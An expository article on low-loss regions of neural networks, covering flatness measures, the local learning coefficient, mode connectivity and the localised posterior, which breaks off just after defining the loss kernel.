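# Low-loss regions of neural networks as a basis for interpretability and data attribution

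## What is a low-loss region, and how is its flatness measured?

A low-loss region of a neural network is the set of parameter settings at which the network performs almost as well as it does at the setting where training stopped. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The trained network is one of a vast number of nearly equivalent networks in this region. Researchers use the region's shape in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and in data attribution, which traces a network's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. If the errors on two photographs rise and fall together when the parameters change slightly, the network probably relies on the same parameters for both.

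Researchers studied low-loss regions before they used them for interpretability or data attribution. Since the 1990s, they have asked whether a network in a wide, flat region does better on new data than one in a narrow, steep region. The long dispute over how to measure flatness produced most of the concepts that the newer methods need.

Write w for the full list of parameters and z for one example, say an image with its correct label. The per-example loss l(z; w) is the network's error on z, small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The mean loss averages this error over the n training examples:

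L_n(w) = (1/n) (l(z_1; w) + … + l(z_n; w))

Training usually starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a little in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. It stops at the trained parameters w*. Plotted against w, the mean loss forms the loss landscape, a surface over a space with one dimension per parameter. For a small tolerance ε, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the low-loss region as all settings w with

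L_n(w) − L_n(w*) < ε.

(They write L_n as a sum and not a mean, which only changes the scale of ε.)

### Different parameters, same function

A network with a single hidden rectified linear unit (ReLU) multiplies its input x by a weight b, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what is left by a second weight a. The ReLU is the middle step, so the output is a·ReLU(bx). With b = 2 and a = 3, the output is 6x for positive x and zero otherwise, and b = 20 and a = 0.3 give the same function. So do any two positive weights with ab = 6, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. These settings form a curve in the plane of a and b. In a network with thousands of ReLU units, the weights into and out of each unit can be rescaled in this way without changing the network's output.

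This is a problem for anyone who tries to interpret a network from its weights. A researcher who assumed that large weights are important would draw different conclusions from the two networks above, although both give the same output for every input. Adam and colleagues give this as a reason to study the whole low-loss set, because a property found only at w* may be an accident of where training ended.

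Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow the statistician Sumio Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions, and singular otherwise. First, different parameters must always give different predictions. Second, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the parameters move, must be positive definite everywhere, so that moving in any direction changes the predictions to first order. The one-unit network is singular because moving along the curve ab = 6 doesn't change its predictions. Watanabe's singular learning theory relates how well such models generalise to data outside the training set to the geometry of their low-loss sets.

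Statisticians had already studied sets of near-optimal models for a different purpose. Leo Breiman used the name *Rashomon*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the situation where many models fit the same data about equally well. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici later defined the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose loss is within a tolerance of a reference model's, and found the minimum and maximum that any model in the set depends on a given input variable. If even the minimum is substantial, every good model in the class relies on that variable. The neural-network work stays closer to one trained w* and focuses more on examples and internal components than on input variables.

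### Curvature and the idea of flat minima

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero and what remains is curvature. For a small displacement δ away from w*,

L_n(w* + δ) ≈ L_n(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. A large eigenvalue means that the loss climbs steeply. A zero eigenvalue means that it does not climb at second order, though it may at fourth. To compare two minima researchers usually reduce the eigenvalues to a single number, either the largest or the sum (the trace).

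Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better. They defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains ..." (quoted in Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, 2017). Their argument is based on description length. A network's parameters take fewer digits to write down in a wide valley, where coarse rounding does no harm, than in a narrow one, where a small rounding error spoils the network. On this view, a shorter description means a simpler model. If the low-loss region fills a thousandth of some reference ball around the minimum, picking it out takes about 10 bits, and if it fills a millionth, about 20. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted a minimum to be equally flat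 for each parameter, not just flat in most directions.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016, when they found in experiments that networks trained on large batches of examples do worse on new data, and that this drop in performance correlates with the sharpness of the minima that training reaches. They measured sharpness by subtracting the loss at the minimum from the highest loss in a small neighbourhood around it, then dividing by one plus the loss at the minimum. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method from 2021, searches for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, and it improves image classifiers.

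*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two assumptions behind one explanation of deep learning's success. The explanation requires both that flat minima generalise better and that gradient descent favours minima of large volume. It still does not explain why deep learning works well only with large datasets.

### The rescaling objection

If the one-unit network is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target 6, and the loss is ½(ab − 6)², then every positive pair with ab = 6 is a minimum. The Hessian at each minimum has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The second eigenvalue is 13 at a = 3, b = 2 and about 400 at a = 0.3, b = 20. Both minima give the same function, but the second is about thirty times sharper by the usual measure. Increasing b further while keeping ab = 6 makes the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

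Dinh and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks generally. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and the next layer's by 1/α leaves the predictions unchanged, but it multiplies the first layer's block of the Hessian by 1/α² and the next layer's block by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent whose top eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, a similar rescaling increases all the non-zero eigenvalues at once, except for at most as many as the smallest layer has parameters.

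Keskar's measure fails for a different reason. If we shrink the first layer until its norm equals the radius of the neighbourhood, and enlarge the second layer to compensate, the neighbourhood contains a parameter setting whose first layer is all zeros. A network with that setting gives the same output for every input, so the highest loss in the neighbourhood is at least the loss of the best constant guess.

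Volume has the opposite defect. In the one-unit example, the low-loss region is an endless strip between two hyperbolas, so its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. All such minima are therefore equally flat when flatness is measured by volume.

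Dinh and colleagues object to using flatness to explain generalisation as long as its measured value can change while the network's function stays the same. This objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalise well have tended to be flatter. They also could not show the same flaw in a variant of Keskar's measure that searches only a random subspace, at least without changing how the network parametrises its weights.

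### Does a better measure predict generalisation?

Adaptive sharpness is a measure of flatness that is unaffected by rescaling. It perturbs each parameter in proportion to its size, so a weight of 20 moves ten times as far as a weight of 2. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested it on modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the whole study, sharpness correlated more strongly with training choices such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) than with generalisation. In several settings, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training distribution.

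In a second large study, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained three families of image classifier with and without common forms of regularisation (techniques meant to improve generalisation), using matched random seeds. Two of their three sharpness measures are unaffected by rescaling layers. The regularised networks were often sharper, and often also more accurate, better calibrated and more robust. Even sharpness-aware minimisation frequently ended at sharper minima than plain training did. Among the unregularised networks, flatter minima still tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, but this association disappeared when data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation were used together. It is hard to argue that flatness causes good generalisation if the association holds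 within one training recipe but fails across recipes. The researchers instead interpret sharpness as a reflection of how complicated the learned function is. In support, they report synthetic tasks in which a tighter decision boundary produced a sharper minimum even though the network classified perfectly.

Some recent papers still defend flatness, using better-chosen measures. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft rank of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. They show that this count captures the expected generalisation gap in the large-data limit, provided the network is calibrated and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with certain derivatives of the output. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) claims a strong correlation with generalisation for an entropy-based measure, but notes that measures with the same invariance can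 differ in how well they track generalisation. Parameter size also matters. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of theoretical guarantees, weigh sharpness against parameter size, and simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other.

A more thorough approach removes the symmetries before measuring flatness. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry as one point and measures curvature on the resulting space. He proves that flatness there limits how sharply the output responds to changes in the input, which in turn limits the generalisation error. The proofs assume squared loss, a perfect fit to the training data and training examples that cover the input space well. His numerical check, on a network of ten neurons, tests a different part of the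 argument, an upper bound on flatness that follows from the stability of training. All 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size stayed within the bound, which is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment is too small to be evidence about real networks.

Flatness measures must also account for symmetries other than rescaling. A classifier's last layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on their differences. Adding the same vector to every row of that layer's weights therefore changes no prediction. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that a shortcut formula for relative flatness, one of the measures unaffected by rescaling, grows without limit under this shift, although the exact quantity does not change. The same mistake was thus still present in working tools nine years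 after Dinh and colleagues pointed it out. Even setting one class's weights to zero as a reference, a standard convention in statistics, doubles the shortcut's value on average compared with centred weights.

On this evidence, low sharpness does not reliably indicate good generalisation across networks and training methods, though it may be informative within a narrow family. Interpretability methods that use the low-loss region do not require flatter networks to generalise better, but they do require the region's shape to depend on what the network computes rather than on an arbitrary choice of scale for its weights.

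### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory has a quantity that meets this requirement. Its definition uses the population loss L(w), the average of the per-example loss over the whole distribution of data and not just the n training examples. Suppose w* is a local minimum of L. Draw a ball around it, small enough that no setting inside has a lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds its value at w* by less than ε. The ball takes care of the endless strips. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and Lau and colleagues, adapting a result of Watanabe's, define the local learning coefficient λ as the exponent in

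V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number, equal to 1 in the simplest cases.

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the minimum is shaped like a bowl, and the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. A direction with curvature μ has a half-axis of √(2ε/μ), so each of the d half-axes shrinks in proportion to √ε. The volume therefore shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2. The curvatures affect only c.

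The loss (u + v)² has two parameters, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The condition (u + v)² < ε describes a straight strip whose length depends on the ball and whose width is proportional to √ε. So λ is ½, the same as for a regular model with one parameter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this example to show how changes that cancel each other lower λ.

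A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ contributes ¼ to the coefficient, because u⁴ < ε holds for u up to ε^(1/4) on either side of the minimum. If ε becomes ten thousand times smaller, a quadratic direction narrows by a factor of 100, but a quartic direction narrows only by a factor of 10. The Hessian at the minimum cannot distinguish a quartic direction from one that the network does not use, because both have zero curvature. The coefficient does distinguish them, because an unused direction contributes 0.

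If the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions to λ add, so u² + v⁴ gives λ = ¾. Ji and colleagues describe λ as a count of constrained directions, weighted by how the loss rises along them. For a quadratic loss whose Hessian has rank r, λ is r/2. The product u²v⁴ is zero along both axes, but the band around the line v = 0, whose width is of order ε^(1/4), contains most of the volume, so λ at the origin is ¼ rather than ¾. For u²v², the bands around the two axes contribute equally, and such ties produce the logarithmic factor in the formula.

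In the one-unit network, the rescaling objection applies to the constant c but not to the exponent. The low-loss strip has a width of about 2√(2ε)/√(a² + b²). With ε = 0.005, that is 0.055 at a = 3, b = 2 and 0.010 at a = 0.3, b = 20, so comparing widths would again make the second minimum look sharper. But dividing ε by four halves both widths, so the exponent is ½ at both points.

Lau and colleagues prove this invariance for any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse. Close to w*, such a change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, so it can change c but not the rate at which the volume vanishes as ε goes to zero. The argument works only in that limit, because the volume at any fixed ε depends on the parametrisation. A practical measurement uses a finite tolerance and usually a round neighbourhood in the raw weights, so it is not automatically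 invariant. The proof also does not establish that sampling recovers λ accurately.

The definition also requires w* to be a minimum of the population loss, which training does not guarantee. Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the loss with the divergence between the trained network's predictions and the altered network's, which is zero at w* by construction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same kind of divergence in a related measure of local volume.

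What does a low or high value mean? With a large λ, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, few nearby settings keep the loss low, and the solution counts as complex; with a small λ many do. In bits, halving an already small ε costs about λ more of them. For Bayesian models, which spread probability over parameters and do not settle on one setting, there is a theorem behind this reading. The negative log probability that the model assigns to the data, restricted to the neighbourhood of w*, is approximately

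n L_n(w*) + λ log n.

A Bayesian learner therefore favours the region with the lower λ when two regions have equal loss. In a regular model, the second term is (d/2) log n, the classical penalty for the number of parameters. Earlier attempts to include flatness added half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined when any eigenvalue is zero.

For networks trained by gradient descent there is no such theorem, and Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the connection with generalisation carries over. They did find that in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated λ and a higher test accuracy. But Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness is also correlated with the learning rate, and that the learning rate is associated with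 better generalisation in some settings and worse in others. A low λ may likewise be a by-product of the training choices rather than the reason for the higher accuracy.

λ measures how precisely a particular model must set its parameters, not how simple the task is. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The loss rises quadratically around the simple function at w = 1, where λ is ½, and as the sixteenth power of w around the lookup table at w = 0, where λ is 1/16. The lookup table therefore counts as the simpler solution, because w can be set less precisely there. They conjecture that real networks are less prone to this mismatch, because their weights work more like a program than like a dial between two fixed answers.

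## Are separate low-loss regions connected, and what does the connection show?

The local learning coefficient describes the loss landscape around one trained network. If the same architecture is trained twice from different random parameters, the two runs end at parameters w_A and w_B that lie far apart, and the resulting networks make partly different mistakes. The two points belong to one low-loss region if the loss stays low along some path between them, and to separate regions otherwise. Several groups have asked whether the existence of such a path also shows if the two networks solve the task in the same way.

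The simplest path is the straight line w_t = (1 − t)w_A + t·w_B, with t running from 0 to 1. Its barrier is the largest value along the line of

L(w_t) − [(1 − t)L(w_A) + t·L(w_B)],

which is the loss at w_t minus a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. They are mode-connected if any path, curved or straight, keeps the loss low ("mode" is another word for a minimum here).

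Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a loss barrier on the straight line between them and still be connected by a curve of zero loss. This happens even in the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx). The settings a = 3, b = 2 and a = 0.3, b = 20 both have ab = 6 and zero loss. At their midpoint, a = 1.65, b = 11, the product is 18.15 and the loss is about 74. The loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 6 that joins them.

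### Finding a curved path

In a large network nobody knows the curve in advance. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found one by training it. They held the two trained networks fixed and adjusted a third setting θ that bends the path:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w_A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w_B.

Each training step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at φ(t) and moves θ a little to reduce it. Over many steps this lowers the average loss along the path. A path made of two straight segments that meet at θ also works.

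On CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% at the midpoint of the straight line between two VGG-16 networks (an older image classifier), which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. For two newer designs, the 158-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet, the highest errors along the straight line were 80% and 66%. Loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the trained curves.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues reached the same result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two minima and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none could slide back towards the ends. Where the loss between two neighbours was higher than expected, they inserted more networks. They did this for ten minima per architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100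 (a version with 100 classes). Training loss was essentially flat along the final paths, and test error rose slightly. They conjectured that all parameter settings with loss below a certain low value form a single connected set.

A path found by search gives only an upper bound on the lowest possible barrier, because a better path may exist. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, together they form a path from A to C whose highest loss is the larger of the two paths' highest losses. With ten networks, finding paths from one network to each of the other nine therefore gives an upper bound for all 45 pairs.

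The networks along these curves make different predictions, so they are not just rescaled copies of each other. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the path, the error fell as much as when they averaged the two endpoints. Averaging identical predictions would not have reduced the error. Different curves can also join the same two networks: two searches between one pair of VGG-16 networks found curves whose bends were 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found low-loss volumes of several dimensions that join many independently trained networks.

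Spare neurons make detours of this kind possible. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Swapping the units changes the parameters but not the function. Halfway along the straight line between the two versions, however, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. A third unit with an output weight of zero lets us make the swap without changing the output at any point. We can set its input weight equal to the first unit's, then gradually shift the output weight from the first unit to the third. The first unit's output weight is now zero, so it can replace the second unit in the same way, and the second can then replace the third.

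For a class of activation functions that excludes the plain ReLU, Berfin Simsek and colleagues proved that one spare neuron per layer is enough to connect all zero-loss parameter settings. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) gives a counterexample outside those assumptions, a two-layer network that has more parameters than it needs but whose optima are not all connected. In practice, connectivity generally holds among the minima that training finds.

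### When the straight line is flat

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) that networks sharing the start of their training tend to be linearly connected. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) summarises their finding for large image classifiers, which is that two runs with the same first few epochs (passes through the training data) end in the same linearly connected region, even though they diverge afterwards. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues later found the same for image classifiers that start from one pretrained network, whereas networks trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started with identical random parameters.

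Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most barriers between independently trained networks come from the arbitrary order of their neurons. As in the |x| example, two networks may have the same neurons in different positions, and averaging the networks position by position mixes unrelated neurons. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa gave three algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match another's. One runs both networks on the same inputs and, layer by layer, pairs the neurons whose activations agree best. After reordering, the researchers found no barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They argued that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin after accounting for neuron order, though they also gave a counterexample.

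According to *BUMP* (2026), the original demonstration held only for networks that used layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's activations) and were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard model. Keller Jordan and colleagues extended the result to networks with other kinds of normalisation or none. In 2025, Theus and colleagues gave the first demonstration for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, by allowing a broader set of symmetries than reordering. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that reordering alone is enough for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised sub-networks. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), connectivity generally fails in the raw parameters but often holds after correcting for symmetry.

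Merging more than two networks is harder. To merge them, Git Re-Basin aligns each network with the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean might not have a low loss.

### Barriers between language models with different shortcuts

These results came from image classification. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found different results for text classification. They used copies of BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on a classification task. Copies for the same task differed only in their random seed.

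In one task, MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", but a model that only looks for shared words would answer that it does. A diagnostic set called HANS contains examples like this. The researchers took 100 MNLI models and, for every pair, measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between the two models. They then computed the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, and used it to group the models.

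The models formed two groups with almost equal mean accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples (84.4% and 83.9%). On the HANS examples that test for reliance on word overlap, the groups averaged 30.1% and 9.6%, so even the better group got most of them wrong. That group did worse than the other on examples that test for reliance on sentence structure, such as assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the better group on word overlap, which is also the larger one, uses syntax, while the other, with 12 models, treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Sharpness, by contrast, predicted the HANS score poorly.

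The other two tasks give weaker support. Among 100 models that detect duplicate questions, the two groups scored 0.436 and 0.424 on the diagnostic set (where 1 is perfect), and the barriers correlated more closely with ordinary test performance than with the diagnostic score. Among 48 models that judge grammaticality, only one was separate from the rest. It did best on unfamiliar material, but a single model is weak evidence of a cluster.

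Sorting the models by plain distance in parameter space worked about as well as sorting them by barriers, so the barriers may add little information. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, they found barriers of similar size and no clear groups.

### Barriers between networks that use different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, used the training data to make networks learn different strategies. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without it relied on the object. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. To check this, they tested every network on images with the box, without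 it, with the box in a random place, and with the box kept but the photograph replaced.

One study found curved low-loss paths between networks that rely on a box in the image and networks that rely on the object, but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. A curve found using one version of the images was flat on that version but not on the others.

They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network no longer used the box. When the box had predicted every label in pretraining, even small learning rates produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing reusable about the objects.

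Another experiment comes closer to a causal test because it creates the barrier on purpose. Connectivity-based fine-tuning trains the network on 2,500 clean images and adds two terms to the loss. The barrier term raises the loss on boxed images along the line back to the old network. The invariance term pulls together the network's average internal representations of boxed and clean images of the same class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks pretrained with the cue in 70% of images; for CIFAR-100, the box's colour also depended on the class.

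| Data and method | No box | Box | Random box | Photo replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, both terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, no barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, both terms | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100, no barrier term | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |

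After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still rely mostly on the box, scoring highly when the box matches the label and the photograph does not. On CIFAR-100, the invariance term alone hardly reduces this reliance. Adding the barrier term does reduce it, though some remains. On CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone produces much of the reduction.

A barrier alone does not determine what the network learns instead. In a third dataset, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to the photograph. With the barrier term but not the invariance term, accuracy was 74.6% without the clothing and 28.2% with it, because the network had learned to treat the clothing as evidence against the class it indicated.

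### What follows from a barrier, or from its absence

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. Their proof covers only a simplified network with one hidden layer and a perfect fit to the data. The condition about symmetries is necessary because the one-unit network would otherwise be a counterexample, with a barrier of 74 between two weight settings that compute the same function. In practice, researchers can't be sure they have met this condition, because finding the best reordering of units is computationally intractable and the matching algorithms are approximate. Before 2025, a barrier between two transformers might have been due only to symmetries that the matching left out.

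The conjecture is also hard to refute because mechanistic similarity is relative to a list of input changes, so a defender can always attribute an unexplained barrier to a change that nobody tested. For example, the RoBERTa models' barriers do not correspond to the HANS scores but might correspond to something else. A barrier that remains after a good attempt at alignment is a reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but it isn't evidence of any particular difference.

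The reverse inference, from no barrier to a shared mechanism, is weaker, and Lubana and colleagues explicitly decline to make it. Suppose a linear model predicts y from two inputs that are always equal in the training data, say a measure of shape and a measure of background. The weights (1, 0) use only shape and the weights (0, 1) use only background, but every weighted average of them fits the data perfectly, so there is no barrier. Wide networks may behave similarly. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a finding that networks become linearly connected as they get wider, even without reordering their neurons. The proposed explanation is that each network's weights act mostly on directions that the other's do not, so the averaged network works like an ensemble of the two. If so, two networks with quite different mechanisms could be averaged without increasing the loss.

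### Measuring the barrier example by example

In the linear model, the loss on the training data is flat along the line, but the loss on examples with random backgrounds climbs steadily from the shape end to the background end. Opposite changes within one dataset can also cancel in the mean. If the loss rises by 0.4 on half the examples and falls by 0.4 on the other half, the mean stays the same.

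Juneja and colleagues measured loss along a curved path between a model that relies on word matching and one that uses syntax. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples was nearly constant, while the loss on HANS examples, where word overlap is misleading, rose to a peak. Something that the HANS examples depend on therefore changed along the path, but the ordinary examples did not need it. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* ranks training images by the barrier in each image's own loss early in training, to choose which images to use for a short initial phase of training.

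Such measurements can separate examples that a given change disturbs from examples that it leaves alone, but they do not measure how closely two examples are related. The barrier gives one number per example, and two photographs can have equal barriers for unrelated reasons. Comparing their full loss curves along the path would not solve this, because many examples get worse in the middle of a bad path, and their curves would look alike whether or not they share anything. A path is also a single route through a space with millions of dimensions, and Garipov and colleagues' two bends show that another search would have found another route. A pairwise score needs many different displacements of the parameters and a rule for weighting them, and covariance under a probability distribution provides both.

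### Can a sampler travel between solutions?

If low-loss paths join independently trained networks, an algorithm that moves randomly through parameter space, favouring low loss, might reach all of them. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on small networks of up to seven layers and 64 hidden units, trained on standard regression datasets. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which many statisticians treat as the gold standard for this kind of sampling, and a self-tuning version of it. They ran up to 12 separate chains of up to 8,000 samples each.

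The chains did not mix. In the first layer, each stayed near its own values, with gaps between them. In deeper layers the chains moved more and overlapped, but in the output layer they separated again. Sommer and colleagues suggest that units in the middle layers have more freedom to swap roles, while the outer layers are constrained by the data. Extending the warm-up from 10,000 steps to as many as 100,000 almost never improved performance. The chains also differed in their predictions, so they were not all sampling the same network with its units reordered.

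Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, offer an explanation that doesn't need a barrier in the loss. They measured the curvature along low-loss paths and found that it rises away from the trained networks. Such a path is like a level corridor that narrows in the middle. A person taking random steps hits the walls sooner in the narrow part, which on average pushes them back towards the wide ends. During training, this effect lasts longer than ordinary loss barriers.

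One way around this is to choose a low-loss subspace first and sample only inside it. *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) describes work by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues that did this. Sommer and colleagues instead train several networks in the ordinary way and start one chain at each. A warm-up of 100 steps was then enough, and on most of their datasets the combined chains predicted better than an ensemble of the trained networks. They tested only samplers that use the full dataset at every step, which takes too much computation for large models. The interpretability methods built on low-loss regions use small batches and stay near a single trained network, so their results describe that training run and could differ for another seed.

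## How can a low-loss region show that two examples are related?

If the same small parameter changes raise or lower the loss on two examples together, the network probably handles both with shared parameters. This test only works with changes that keep the mean loss low, because a large random change ruins the network and raises the loss on nearly all examples, whether or not they have anything in common.

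The covariance of two losses is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the losses tend to be high at the same parameter settings, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. To take the average, we need a probability distribution over parameter settings.

### The localised posterior

Adam and colleagues use the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w)) · exp(−(γ/2)|w − w*|²).

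This is the localised posterior, which they call the probe distribution. (Their L_n is a sum over examples, so n does not appear in their formula.) Lau and colleagues introduced it earlier to estimate the local learning coefficient λ, and later work such as *Patterning* (2026) uses the same form.

The factor exp(−nβL_n(w)) makes high-loss settings improbable. It shrinks to about 37% of its value each time the mean loss rises by 1/(nβ), so 1/(nβ) acts as the tolerance ε. β is called the "inverse temperature" because a physical system visits high-energy states more often when it is hot (small β). Lau and colleagues estimate λ as nβ times the average excess loss under this distribution, so networks drawn from it have a mean loss roughly λ/(nβ) above the trained network's.

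The factor exp(−(γ/2)|w − w*|²) is a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on the trained parameters. It keeps the distribution from spreading to other solutions. It also keeps the total probability finite, as a distribution requires. Without it, the total along an endless low-loss strip, like that of the one-unit network, would be infinite. In Bayesian terms the Gaussian is a prior, but it is centred on the result of training, whereas a prior normally expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. The localised posterior is therefore better understood as a tool for examining one network than as a statement of belief.

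In a direction where the mean loss has curvature μ, the distribution has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nβμ + γ). The loss determines the spread if nβμ is much larger than γ, and the Gaussian determines it if γ is much larger. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, Adam and colleagues set nβ to 20 and γ to 4,000, so the loss matters more than the Gaussian only where the curvature exceeds 200. In much flatter directions, the standard deviation is about 0.016 regardless of the exact curvature. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ can outweigh the loss, leaving samples that no longer reflect the local geometry.

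### Replacing the hard edge

The low-loss region ends abruptly where the excess loss reaches ε, but the localised posterior has no edge. Adam and colleagues connect the two with a Laplace transform. Write x for a setting's excess loss above the minimum, and t for nβ. Then

exp(−tx) = t ∫ₓ^∞ exp(−tε) dε.

The integral runs over exactly those tolerances ε at which the setting counts as low-loss. The soft weighting is therefore a blend of all the hard-edged regions, in which those with large tolerances count for less. Now take any quantity f(w), such as the loss on one example, and let g(ε) be its integral over the region with tolerance ε. The average of f under the soft weighting is

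(t/Z) ∫₀^∞ exp(−tε) g(ε) dε,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Apart from the factor in front, this is the Laplace transform of g. Since the transform can be inverted, the averages at all temperatures contain the same information as the integrals at all tolerances. An experiment at a single temperature recovers only one blurred summary of them. The proof leaves out the Gaussian, but including it only means that volume near w* counts for more.

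The soft edge also avoids creating a correlation between examples that share no parameters. Suppose the mean loss is proportional to a² + b², and one example has loss a²/2 and another b²/2. The hard-edged region is then a disc, and for points spread evenly over it the two losses have a correlation of −1/3, because a large a² leaves little room for b². The soft distribution gives a correlation of zero, which is the sensible answer for two such examples. In a round region with d parameters, the hard edge produces a correlation of −1/(d + 1), which becomes negligible in large networks.

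### The loss kernel

The loss kernel is the covariance of two per-example losses under the localised posterior:

K(z, z′) = Cov[l(z; w), l(z′; w)].

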